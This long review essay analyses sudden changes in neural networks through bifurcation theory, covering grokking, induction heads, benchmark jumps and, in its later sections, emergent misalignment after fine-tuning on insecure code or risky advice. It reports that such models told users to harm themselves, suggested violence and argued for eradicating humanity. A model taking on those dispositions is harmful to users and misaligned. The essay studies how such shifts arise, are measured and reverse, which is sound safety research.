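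This is unusually clean evidence of a bifurcation in a trained network, partly because Itin imposed the sweep and started from a well-trained state, where the sharpest direction behaved almost linearly. The theory fits less closely when the sharpness rises by itself. In 15 runs of ResNet-32, a 32-layer image-recognition network, the overshoot past the threshold grew with the speed of sharpening, as the theory predicts, but it was larger than the simple model predicts, and Itin could not identify what determines its size.

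A supercritical flip is also a poor candidate for a sudden gain in ability, because it makes the loss oscillate, and a learning rate far above the threshold can make training diverge.

### A recurrent network's activity as the state

A recurrent network repeatedly computes its next activity from its current activity. With fixed weights it is itself a dynamical system, with equilibria and cycles, and training changes the weights slowly enough that they act as control parameters. Most large language models do not settle into an equilibrium or cycle within a single pass from input to output, although they do feed each generated word back in as input, so what follows applies to them at most indirectly.

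In a Hopfield network, each memory is a stable equilibrium, and the network recalls it by settling into that equilibrium from a partial cue. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, trained an 81-neuron network on six random patterns, starting from weights too small to hold any memory. They froze the weights at successive stages of learning and looked for the equilibria. Bifurcations created and destroyed memories, and they caused abrupt forgetting both during training on one task and after a switch to another.

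Fewer types of bifurcation are possible in networks whose activity always moves downhill on an energy landscape. Hess and Morris treat learning in such a network as a path through a family of landscapes, along which memories generically appear or vanish at folds. Symmetry can change the type of bifurcation. The Hopfield equation that Essex and colleagues use stays the same when every neuron's activity changes sign, so a memory that grew out of zero activity would normally emerge at a pitchfork, together with its mirror image.

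A network can also use a fold without crossing it during training. Just past a fold, where dx/dt = r + x² with a small positive r, the activity x takes π/√r to pass through the bottleneck where the equilibria used to be. A network that starts at x = 0, in the middle of the bottleneck, takes half as long, π/(2√r).

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, use this delay to time a model's output. They call the slow region left behind by the fold a ghost. The model has one trainable weight, r, and must keep its output off until time T and on from T to 2T. As long as the output switches on before 2T, the loss is |T − π/(2√r)|, which is zero at r = π²/(4T²). Otherwise the loss is flat and the gradient is zero.

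With T = 100 and r starting ten times too high, the loss in the simulation dropped suddenly after about 1,500 steps. According to the model's equations, the loss falls only from 68 to 61 in the first 1,000 steps, because the passage time is short and changes little with r. It falls from 34 to zero over about the last 35 steps. Because r stays positive throughout, no bifurcation occurs, although the network moves closer to a fold from the far side.

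Training can overshoot the solution because the gradient gets steeper as r falls towards it, and a step that carries r below a quarter of its ideal value lands where the gradient vanishes. Dinc and colleagues calculate that this happens above a learning rate of 3π⁴/(32T⁵), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a delay of T = 100, so doubling the delay makes the largest usable rate 32 times smaller. They then trained a 100-neuron network whose activity reduces to one variable. At a low learning rate, the network learned with an abrupt drop in the loss and ended just past a fold. At a higher rate, it crossed the fold, acquired a stable equilibrium in which its activity got stuck, and stopped learning.

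Other tasks require the network to cross a bifurcation. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) examines how crossing one affects gradient descent. In a recurrent network, a small change in a weight disturbs the activity at every time step, and earlier disturbances persist if the network recovers slowly. If a fraction m of a disturbance survives each step, the effects add up to 1/(1 − m) times the effect of a single step, which is 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. The slowing that serves as a warning signal elsewhere therefore also magnifies the gradient along the one direction in which the activity is slowing.

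Hazelden and Shea-Brown built 32-neuron networks with each of five bifurcations: the flip and the discrete-time versions of the fold, transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf. Near each bifurcation, almost all of the activity's sensitivity to the weights lay along one direction, or two for the Hopf version. Weight updates there help whatever part of the task requires movement in that direction and can harm the rest. In one experiment, a network had to settle at one of two equilibria from some starting states and enter a cycle from others. It learned the equilibria suddenly, near step 8,800, and its error on the cycle rose at the same time. The theory predicted the direction of most such changes.

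The magnified gradient can also make the loss change abruptly at a gradual bifurcation. In another of their networks, the loss dropped sharply near a supercritical pitchfork. The new equilibria grow continuously from the old one as the control parameter changes, but training does not change that parameter at a steady rate. The parameter can speed up near the threshold and cross it within a few steps. The shape of a loss curve plotted against training steps is therefore poor evidence of whether the underlying bifurcation is safe or dangerous.

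The concentration of sensitivity into one direction can be estimated in large networks without computing every derivative, so it might serve as a warning signal during training. Hazelden and Shea-Brown tested it on a network that performs 15 tasks, varying an input instead of the weights. In the memory task they examined closely, the signal peaked where equilibria changed stability. They caution that other slow dynamics can produce the same peak, so a peak does not prove that a bifurcation is near. The signal also cannot be used to identify the type, because fold, transcritical, pitchfork and flip bifurcations all concentrate sensitivity into one direction.

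## Which type, if any, do sudden gains in capability resemble?

Grokking is the best-studied sudden gain in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early, does little better than chance on new ones for thousands of training steps, and then learns to handle them within comparatively few steps. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks that learned clock arithmetic. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must give the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p, often 97. With p = 97, there are 9,409 possible sums. The network trains on perhaps 30 per cent of them and is tested on the rest.

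The plateau and the jump could come from a slow escape from a saddle, without any bifurcation, as in the two-weight network. Researchers have also described grokking as a supercritical pitchfork, as a fold, as a sharp transition of unknown type and as slow relaxation with no transition. These accounts differ on why the network stays on the plateau, and therefore on whether it should recover more slowly from disturbances before it leaves.

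### A pitchfork long before the jump

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, attaches a probe to the network, a small statistical model that describes the network's internal activity as K round clusters of equal width. The probe learns alongside the network but sends nothing back to it. Its control parameter is the precision β, which is one divided by the variance of a cluster. If the clusters are wide compared with the spread of the activity, the best fit puts all their centres at the same point. The smallest curvature of the probe's loss at that point is

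(β/K)(1 − β/β_c), with β_c = 1/(largest variance of the activity in any direction).

When β exceeds β_c, the curvature is negative and the centres move apart along the direction in which the activity varies most. This is a supercritical pitchfork, and as in its normal form, the curvature shrinks to zero linearly as β approaches β_c.

Yang trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on the sums with p = 97. On average, β passed β_c at step 37 and was about 20 times β_c by step 100. The network had memorised its training examples by step 253 and generalised at step 8,900. Yang concludes that the network becomes able to generalise within about 40 steps, then spends thousands more near a saddle, and that the indicator leads test accuracy by about 8,400 steps.

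The evidence linking this pitchfork to grokking is weak. The crossing came within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, including three that never generalised, so it doesn't predict which runs will generalise. The pitchfork also occurs in the probe, which has no influence on the network, so it cannot keep the network on the plateau or cause it to leave. And in the normal form, the system leaves the unstable state faster the farther β is above β_c, yet the three runs that did not generalise reached the highest ratio of β to β_c, about 430.

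Those three runs did not use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Yang finds that the time to generalise scales as the weight decay to the power −1.23. At each step, the optimiser multiplies each weight by 1 − αγ and adds the gradient's contribution, where α is the learning rate (0.001 here) and γ is the weight decay. Decay alone therefore shrinks a weight by a factor of e in 1/(αγ) steps. The table compares this shrinking time with Yang's measured delays, each the mean of three runs.

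| Weight decay γ | Steps to generalise | Shrinking time in steps | Delay in shrinking times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 1,000 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 1,429 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 2,000 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 3,333 | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 5,000 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 10,000 | 14.7 |

The delay varies 17-fold when measured in steps but only twofold in shrinking times. Any process that has to wait for large weights to decay would scale roughly like this, with or without a bifurcation. Yang reports that the power law fits to within 10 per cent, but it is 26 per cent too low at a weight decay of 0.2. The runs without weight decay don't show that such networks never generalise, because they stopped after 50,000 steps, too soon for the average run at a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 to generalise either.

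Yang has better evidence for a pitchfork in sparse autoencoders, networks that split a language model's activity into many separate features. At a pitchfork, small accidents decide which way each feature goes, so the outcome should be partly fixed soon after the crossing. Yang scored each feature by how consistently it responded to a single part of speech. The rank correlation between this score and the feature's final score rose from 0.03 before the crossing to 0.41 by step 1,000 of 20,000. Most of the final ranking was still undetermined at that point, and the result concerns the meaning of features rather than a new ability.

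### Trapped behind a fold

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is stuck in a stable state until noise pushes it out. Their mechanism needs at least three layers. With a penalty c on large weights, the two-weight network has a supercritical pitchfork at c = s, where s is the product it should learn. If the network multiplies its input by three equal weights a instead, the equation becomes

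τ da/dt = −ca + sa² − a⁵.

Near a = 0 the first term dominates, so the state in which the network has learned nothing is stable at every positive c. Any other equilibrium satisfies c = sa − a⁴, which has a positive solution only if c is at most 3(s/4)^(4/3). At that value a fold creates a learned state and an unstable state that separates it from zero. For s = 0.8 the fold is at c = 0.35.

The fold gives advance warning when a network loses the ability, but not when it gains it. If the trainers raise c, a network in the learned state recovers more slowly as it approaches the fold, before the network drops to zero. If they lower c through the fold, a network at zero stays there and still recovers at the rate c/τ. That rate falls in proportion to c and reaches zero only at c = 0, where the unstable state meets the zero state in a transcritical bifurcation. At a fixed positive c, only noise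 can carry the network over the ridge, and its recovery does not slow before the jump.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a linear network with three layers, 170 weights and two features to learn, with s = 0.9 and s = 0.8. They trained it on small random batches, which makes each step noisy. To trap the network without the weaker feature, they set the penalty c just above that feature's fold, which removed the feature, and then lowered c to 0.32. The network regained the feature after about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data), whereas a network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10. After a penalty that removed both features, the network regained them one at a time, in more than 10,000 epochs.

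The escape times were also consistent with noise driving the escape. Noise from random batches has an effective strength proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so Kramers' formula predicts that the logarithm of the escape time increases linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. A linear fit over five learning rates had an R² of 0.991.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, however. By its equations, a feature with s = 0.8 has a lower total loss in the learned state than at zero only if c is below 0.295. At c = 0.32 the loss is 0.340 in the learned state and 0.320 at zero, so noise should carry the network back to zero more easily than away from it. The caption of the plotted runs gives c = 0.03, at which the learned state is better but the ridge is only about 0.00002 high. The slope of the straight line also implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50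 times the calculated height of 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many directions in a space of 170 weights, but their correction is proportional to the noise strength, so it shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

A larger difficulty is that ordinary grokking starts from random weights, and the randomly started network was never trapped. Yang's networks used all their training examples at every step, so they had no batch noise, yet they still generalised after a long delay. Noise pushing a network over a ridge therefore cannot explain those runs. A linear network also cannot memorise random examples, although Ersoy and Wiesner produced a gap between training and test error by using only 25 training examples. The test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. They suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms, of which theirs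 could be one.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel had already compared grokking to a first-order phase transition, one in which the state jumps, as when water boils. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe that theory of a two-layer network as having two valleys, one for memorising and one for generalising, which exchange stability and produce hysteresis. This does not contradict Ersoy and Wiesner's rule that three layers are needed, because that rule applies to linear networks with a penalty on the weights.

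### Sharp, but of which type?

A steep change in a single network does not prove that a phase transition exists. Physicists test for one by enlarging the system, because a true phase transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows, while a merely steep change stops sharpening at some size. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to clock arithmetic in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), using the prime p as the system size.

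They trained 50 networks at every combination of 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions (the share of all possible sums used for training). They then measured how concentrated each trained network's activity was in its five strongest directions. Concentration rose with the training fraction, more steeply for larger primes. Curves for different primes crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, or 0.42 in a second set of runs with larger primes and more closely spaced fractions.

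The variance between the 50 networks peaked near the transition, and the peak kept growing with p. A power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike criterion in the second set. That is strong evidence against this particular levelling-off curve, but no others were tested. The evidence on whether the transition is a jump was mixed. One statistic of the spread between networks pointed to a jump at the largest primes, but the networks near the threshold formed only one group, and a jump should produce two.

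This transition occurs as the training fraction varies between networks, and that fraction stays fixed during a run. It concerns which networks end up generalising, so it gives no warning to someone watching one network train. The rising variance is a difference between separately trained networks, and seeing it requires training dozens of them. Some networks below the threshold may also have only needed longer, because Bi and colleagues stopped training at 40,000 steps and a smaller training fraction lengthens the delay. Yang's networks took 1,250 steps with half of the sums and 8,900 with 30 per cent.

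Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no barrier of the kind Rubin's theory requires, and compared grokking to the relaxation of a glass. A glass is a liquid that cooled too fast to crystallise and moves slowly towards a more stable arrangement. In this view the memorising network is still relaxing, and it generalises without crossing a threshold. Early-warning methods would then have nothing to detect, because no equilibrium loses its stability. Bi and colleagues argue that a general slowdown does not explain why the curves for different primes cross at a common point. Both views could be right, since the final state can depend sharply on the training fraction even if the network relaxes slowly towards it.

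Studies of what the network computes offer another account without a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes how Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had learned modular addition. The network uses trigonometric identities, and the part that does so, its generalising circuit, grows gradually during the plateau. Test accuracy jumps when this circuit is complete, and training then removes the parts that memorised examples. In Varma and colleagues' explanation, the generalising circuit eventually replaces memorisation under weight decay because it needs smaller weights for the same result. They correctly predicted that a network can lose its ability to generalise when training continues on too few examples, which they call ungrokking.

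The size of the generalising circuit is a progress measure, a quantity inside the network that changes steadily before the behaviour changes. The growing product u had the same role in the two-weight network. A progress measure can give earlier notice than test accuracy, but it tracks the new ability itself and does not depend on any loss of stability. Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after working out what the trained network did.

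### A forecast from the network's activity

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked for a measure that does not require knowing the finished circuit. They split the variance of the network's activity into shares p_k along d independent directions and computed

H = −(Σ p_k log p_k)/log d.

This spectral entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. In ten runs of clock addition, H fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when the network generalised, at step 14,360 on average. They fitted the time left as

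steps remaining = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

The paper gives two lead times, 1,020 steps and 12,370 steps. The shorter is the average time between a rapid fall in H and the jump in test accuracy. The longer is counted from the first step at which the forecast came within 20 per cent of the true date, which an observer can identify only afterwards. At a starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the average over all runs. The early forecasts therefore mostly repeat that average and are accurate for typical runs.

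The formula explains about 54 per cent of the variation in the time remaining (R² = 0.543). The error margin for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way, which is large next to a typical delay of 14,000. Truong and colleagues found that H did better than six other predictors, including the size of the weights, but they did not include the number of steps already taken in the comparison. By a rough calculation from the reported spread of grokking times, a straight-line fit to the step count alone would reach an R² of 0.4 to 0.5.

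The threshold is also less reliable than the average of 0.609 suggests. Runs generalised at values of H between 0.584 and 0.654, so some did so before H had fallen to 0.609. In a task that combines permutations instead of numbers, the average was 0.655, and an alarm set at 0.609 would usually have come too late. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler type of network, gave a clear false alarm. Its H fell to 0.15, but it had not generalised after 80,000 steps.

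Truong and colleagues also tested whether the fall in H matters for generalisation. They mixed 10 per cent of another example's activity into each example, which kept H from falling as it normally does, and the network generalised about 5,000 steps later than usual. When they also kept the size of the weights on its normal course, the delay was about 8,300 steps. This is some evidence that concentrating the activity helps the network generalise, although they acknowledge that the mixing could have slowed learning in other ways.

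### Did recovery slow?

None of the grokking experiments described here disturbed a network on its plateau and measured how long it took to return. Truong and colleagues call their exponent of 1.65 consistent with critical slowing down, but it describes how fast H drifts, and that drift speeds up as the jump approaches. According to their formula, H falls 2.5 times as fast with 1,000 steps remaining as with 10,000.

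An equilibrium that approaches a fold at a constant speed also moves faster near the end, which would give an exponent of 2. Before a transcritical bifurcation, only one equilibrium moves, at a steady speed, which would give an exponent of 1. The fitted value lies between 1 and 2, but the fit is too loose to distinguish the two types. The experiments also do not show that the network is at an equilibrium during the plateau.

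A small push along the critical direction would grow throughout the plateau at Yang's saddle, shrink at a steady rate in the trap proposed by Ersoy and Wiesner, and shrink more and more slowly as the system approached a true bifurcation. As with the two-weight network, rising variance alone could not distinguish these cases.

### Do the jumps in language models survive a smoother measure?

Grokking usually occurs in small networks that see a few thousand examples repeatedly. Language models train on vastly more text and repeat little of it. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking apply to such training.

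Sudden gains in language models first attracted attention in comparisons of models of different sizes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected these gains under the name emergent abilities, meaning abilities that no one could predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and counts as correct only if all ten are right. The table shows how the score changes as the model improves on each token.

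| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Log-likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | −3.6 |
| 0.8 | 11% | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | −1.1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | −0.1 |

The first column rises gradually, and the log-likelihood improves most at the start, where the score on complete answers barely changes. Someone who looked only at that score would see a long plateau followed by a jump, although the model had been improving all along. The log-likelihood is therefore useful for forecasting the jump, but it has nothing to do with a bifurcation.

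This explains some reported jumps but not all. Barez and colleagues cite several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal activity. They regard it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the internal mechanism.

Hong and Hong claim a jump of this kind in a language model with only 3.6 million weights, trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The model moved from fragments to complete words at a distinct point that the loss curve did not show. But one of their measures counts correct words, and a word is correct only if all its letters are. If the model steadily got more letters right, that count would rise steeply, for the same reason as in the table.

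### Within one run and across model sizes

The best-studied jump within a single training run concerns induction heads. These parts of a transformer find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will follow again. After "A B C A B", for example, they favour "C". Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model gains from a longer context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. This measure is continuous, yet changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. Induction heads formed in the same period.

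Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, and the jump came earlier. That is good evidence that the heads cause the gain, though the jump could still be an escape from a saddle. According to Barez and colleagues, a controlled study found that many heads develop this behaviour gradually and that the sharp change comes from their combined effect. If so, there may be no single component that an observer could monitor for a loss of stability.

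Some internal changes come before the ability they support. Barez and colleagues describe language models that developed attention to grammatical structure before they improved on a test of grammar, and others that formed circuits for recalling facts during a plateau in factual knowledge. Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers found the ability in the trained model, worked out which part produced it and searched earlier checkpoints for that part. This method misses precursors that no new ability followed, so it cannot show how often a precursor would raise a false alarm.

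A jump across model sizes is different because each model is a separate network that started from its own random weights, so no single system crosses the threshold. Lag-1 autocorrelation across successive model sizes would therefore not measure recovery. Model size can still act as a control parameter for where training ends, as the training fraction does in clock arithmetic. An equivalent test for language models would require training many copies at each size and checking whether their results vary more near the threshold, which is very expensive for large models.

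Researchers can forecast the abilities of larger models without early-warning theory. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in less capable models than usual. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolated to zero data. According to Barez and colleagues, this predicted whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times more computation. The method assumes that the shift follows a regular curve, but it does not require a particular type of transition.

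### Why a benchmark can jump while an index climbs steadily

The same effect appears in the scores of the strongest models. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 QbitAI reported a score of 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI, which publishes FrontierMath, also combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the index's best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

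These figures are compatible if a test score follows an S-shaped curve in general ability. Take

score = 1/(1 + e^(−0.4(C − D))),

where C is the model's index and D the difficulty of the test. The slope of 0.4 is chosen here to suit FrontierMath. A model 7 points below the difficulty scores 6 per cent, and one 9 points above it scores 97 per cent. At 14 points a year, the frontier covers those 16 points in about 14 months. C rises at a constant rate throughout, so the jump in the score comes from the shape of the curve and the position of the test. Test writers tend to aim just beyond the best current models, which makes it likely that a new benchmark will soon reach the steep part.

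A steady index does not prove that every skill improves steadily, either. If a hundred skills each appeared overnight but at different times, their average would rise one point at a time and look smooth. Barez and colleagues give a similar reason why a language model's overall loss can fall smoothly while the model learns particular things abruptly.

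## Which type, if any, do sudden changes of disposition resemble?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a small dataset of programming answers that contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Fine-tuning on matched harmless data did not have this effect. Betley and colleagues called this spread from narrow training to broad harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

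Later that year Turner and colleagues reproduced the change with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. They found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime within a narrow window of training. In the simplest case, rank 1, the adapter is the product of two vectors, A and B, so a researcher can track its direction through training.

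### Harmful, safe and harmful again

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to repeat this result and then reverse it. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model with 14 billion weights, and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. In one series of runs, they trained the model on risky, then safe, then risky answers. Another series began and ended with safe ones. Each phase lasted about 700 steps. Some runs used a rank-1 adapter and others used a rank-32 adapter, which can change the model in many more directions.

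To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions at intervals during training. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The model became misaligned soon after it was first trained on the risky answers, but internal signs of a sharp transition were harder to find. Turner and colleagues had seen a spike in the gradient norm, the overall size of the slope that training follows. Rao and colleagues found only one spike, near step 200, which they considered spurious. They suggest that the model resists becoming misaligned, because the gradient norm was lower during safe training than during risky training. Answer length could also explain this difference, because their safe answers were originally much longer, and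 averaging over more words tends to make a gradient smaller.

They also measured how sharply the adapter turned. At each step, they computed the cosine of the angle between the displacements from the current vector to the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. The cosine spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, but in later phases it rose and fell in waves that grew larger with each change of data. The spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, although this comparison is imperfect because the plotted directions came from rank-1 runs and the cited misalignment rates came from rank-32 runs. Even a spike that coincided with the rise would be weak evidence of a bifurcation, because weights that leave a saddle also arrive along one direction and depart along another.

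Realignment at first looked almost instantaneous, because five training steps on safe answers, or 40 examples, removed most of the misalignment. In the rank-1 runs, the model then stayed aligned through a second round of risky training, as if the safe phase had made it resistant.

The immunity came from the data, because the realigned model could become misaligned again once the researchers had matched the length of each safe answer to that of its risky counterpart. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They are less consistent about how fast the model realigned after this correction. They write in the abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but in the caption to the corrected run that realignment followed soon after. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is real but more brittle than earlier work implied.

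### What each type predicts

In a bifurcation model of this behaviour, the strength of the harmful disposition is the state and the harmful share of the training data is the control parameter. The bifurcation types differ in how the disposition changes when that share rises slowly and falls again.

| Mechanism | As the harmful share rises | As it falls | Recovery from a small push |
|---|---|---|---|
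| Two folds | jumps at a high share | jumps back at a lower share | slows before each jump |
| Supercritical pitchfork | grows from zero as the square root of the distance past one threshold | retraces its path | slows on both sides of the threshold |
| Transcritical | grows from zero in proportion to that distance | retraces its path | slows on both sides of the threshold |
| No bifurcation | changes smoothly, perhaps steeply | retraces its path | may slow, but never stops |

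A subcritical pitchfork would also show two thresholds. A Hopf bifurcation would make the disposition cycle while the data stayed the same, but plain gradient flow cannot produce cycles.

Pitchfork and transcritical bifurcations need special structure that fine-tuning probably does not provide. A pitchfork requires symmetry between the two directions in which the model could change, but harmful data favour one of them. A transcritical bifurcation requires that a model with no trace of the disposition stay in equilibrium at every share of harmful data, but each harmful example pushes it away. If either structure is slightly broken, the transition becomes a fold or a smooth response.

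### Why switching all the data at once cannot decide

Let p be the harmful share, from 0 to 1, and let x be the disposition, negative for an aligned model and positive for a misaligned one. Suppose the disposition reinforces itself:

dx/dt = (2p − 1) + x − x³.

This system has two folds. When the harmful share p rises slowly, x increases gradually to −0.58, then jumps to 1.15 at p = 69 per cent. When p falls, x jumps back at 31 per cent. At 50 per cent, x settles at −1 if the system started out aligned and at +1 if it started out misaligned.

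Now remove the reinforcing term:

dx/dt = (2p − 1) − x³.

This system changes steeply, from −0.27 at a share of 49 per cent to +0.27 at 51 per cent, but it has only one state at each share and no hysteresis.

Switching p from 0 to 1 carries the first system across x = 0 after 1.6 time units and the second after 0.84. Switching back reverses both just as quickly. An experimenter who saw only these switches would see a rapid change each time but could not tell which equation produced it, because 0 and 100 per cent lie outside the range where the two systems differ. The retraining cycles rule out only the extreme case in which a misaligned model stays misaligned when retrained on purely safe data.

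A better experiment would raise the share from 0 to 100 percent and lower it back to 0 in steps of, say, 10 percentage points, training at each level until the scores settle. The paired answers that Rao and colleagues built suit this well, since the questions and the answer lengths can stay the same while the share changes. Dividing the 6,000 questions among the 20 changes of level gives 300 fresh questions per level before any repeat. Repeating the sweep at half the speed would then check whether any gap between the two thresholds is true hysteresis or just a delay.

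A version that needs less compute would copy the yeast experiment, in which cultures started at different densities. Researchers could train one aligned and one misaligned copy of the model on the same 50 per cent mixture and check whether they end up alike.

If the two copies end up different, that still doesn't prove a fold. Large networks have many directions along which the loss is flat, so two copies can settle at different points in the same valley. Starting more copies from intermediate points would help distinguish these cases. They should end at intermediate dispositions if the valley is flat, but in one of two groups if a ridge separates the original copies.

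### Studies that varied the harmful share

Several groups have trained models on mixtures, but they used a fresh copy of the original model for each mixture, so their results show only how a model enters the new disposition.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared at 75 per cent for insecure code and at 25 per cent for subtly wrong health advice. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Jian Ouyang, Arman T and Ge Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, testing five shares of bad answers. Incorrect code had no effect on moral alignment, and incorrect financial, health and legal advice had a noticeable effect only above 75 per cent. They warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10 per cent, but this contradicts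 their results section. The two studies found very different thresholds for health advice, but they used different datasets and judging methods, so a reported threshold may depend as much on the experiment as on the model.

The choice of test questions can also hide the onset. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed recipes for poisoned fish dishes with harmless recipes for other food, so that 10, 20 or 30 per cent were harmful. Mixing could suppress misalignment on ordinary questions, but the models gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and did so more often when the share of harmful recipes was higher.

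The OpenAI researchers found an earlier sign inside the model. A "toxic persona" feature from their sparse autoencoder, which responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, became substantially more active at a harmful share of only 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. Like the progress measures for grokking, this feature tracks the change itself and not a loss of stability.

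They also reversed the misalignment. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code recovered after further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. The gap between 6,000 and 120 examples doesn't show hysteresis, which would be a difference between the share of harmful data at which the model becomes misaligned and the share at which it recovers. Models also don't need all 6,000 examples to become misaligned. In a third study, described below, misalignment began within the first 16 training steps.

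The nearest thing to a return path comes from a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) treats the method's parameter β as the strength of the pressure, although in the original derivation β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. Five runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another five trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01.

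| Test | β = 0.01 throughout | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting a user's false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Positive scores mean that the model favoured the correct answer. Pollanen calls the difference hysteresis. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and no group spent 400 steps at 0.01, so the difference could come from the path or from the extra training. The last row is the closest to a disposition and the least certain. None of the differences is significant at the 5 per cent level after a standard correction for three comparisons.

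*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another way that history can matter, which it calls a "rehearsal priming effect". A model that has lost its safety training through later fine-tuning relearns the behaviour much faster than it first learned it. In either of the equations above, x alone determines what happens next, so two models with the same disposition would realign at the same speed. Priming means that a behavioural score leaves out part of the model's state, and someone who tracked only the score during a sweep could mistake the effect of earlier training for a second threshold.

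### How a cut-off makes a jump

The misalignment rate depends on a cut-off score, usually 30, which can make a gradual change appear sudden, as can happen when scoring capabilities. Suppose the average alignment score falls steadily from 80 to 20, and individual answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10.

| Average score | Answers below 30 | Answers below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 0.1% |
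| 70 | 0% | 2% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 40 | 16% | 84% |
| 30 | 50% | 98% |
| 20 | 84% | 99.9% |

With a cut-off of 30, no more than 2 per cent of answers count as misaligned until the average score is halfway through its total change. That share then rises to 84 per cent over the second half. Raising the cut-off to 50 moves the apparent threshold by 20 points, although the model is the same.

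Real scores seem less sensitive to the choice of cut-off than this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EMERGE that scores eight harmful behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and recomputed the results for 15 combinations of cut-offs, which hardly changed the ranking of the models. The average size of each model's shift typically varied by 3 to 12 per cent, apart from one model that had barely shifted. This suggests that most answers score close to one end of the scale, where the exact cut-off matters little. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise reports that moving a cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the misalignment rates but preserved the contrast between models before and after fine-tuning.

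Both checks compare finished models, so they cannot show whether a cut-off distorted the shape of the curve between the two endpoints. The coherence requirement adds a second cut-off, which can matter more. In one of the eight models, the share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points after fine-tuning, so the misalignment rate came from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

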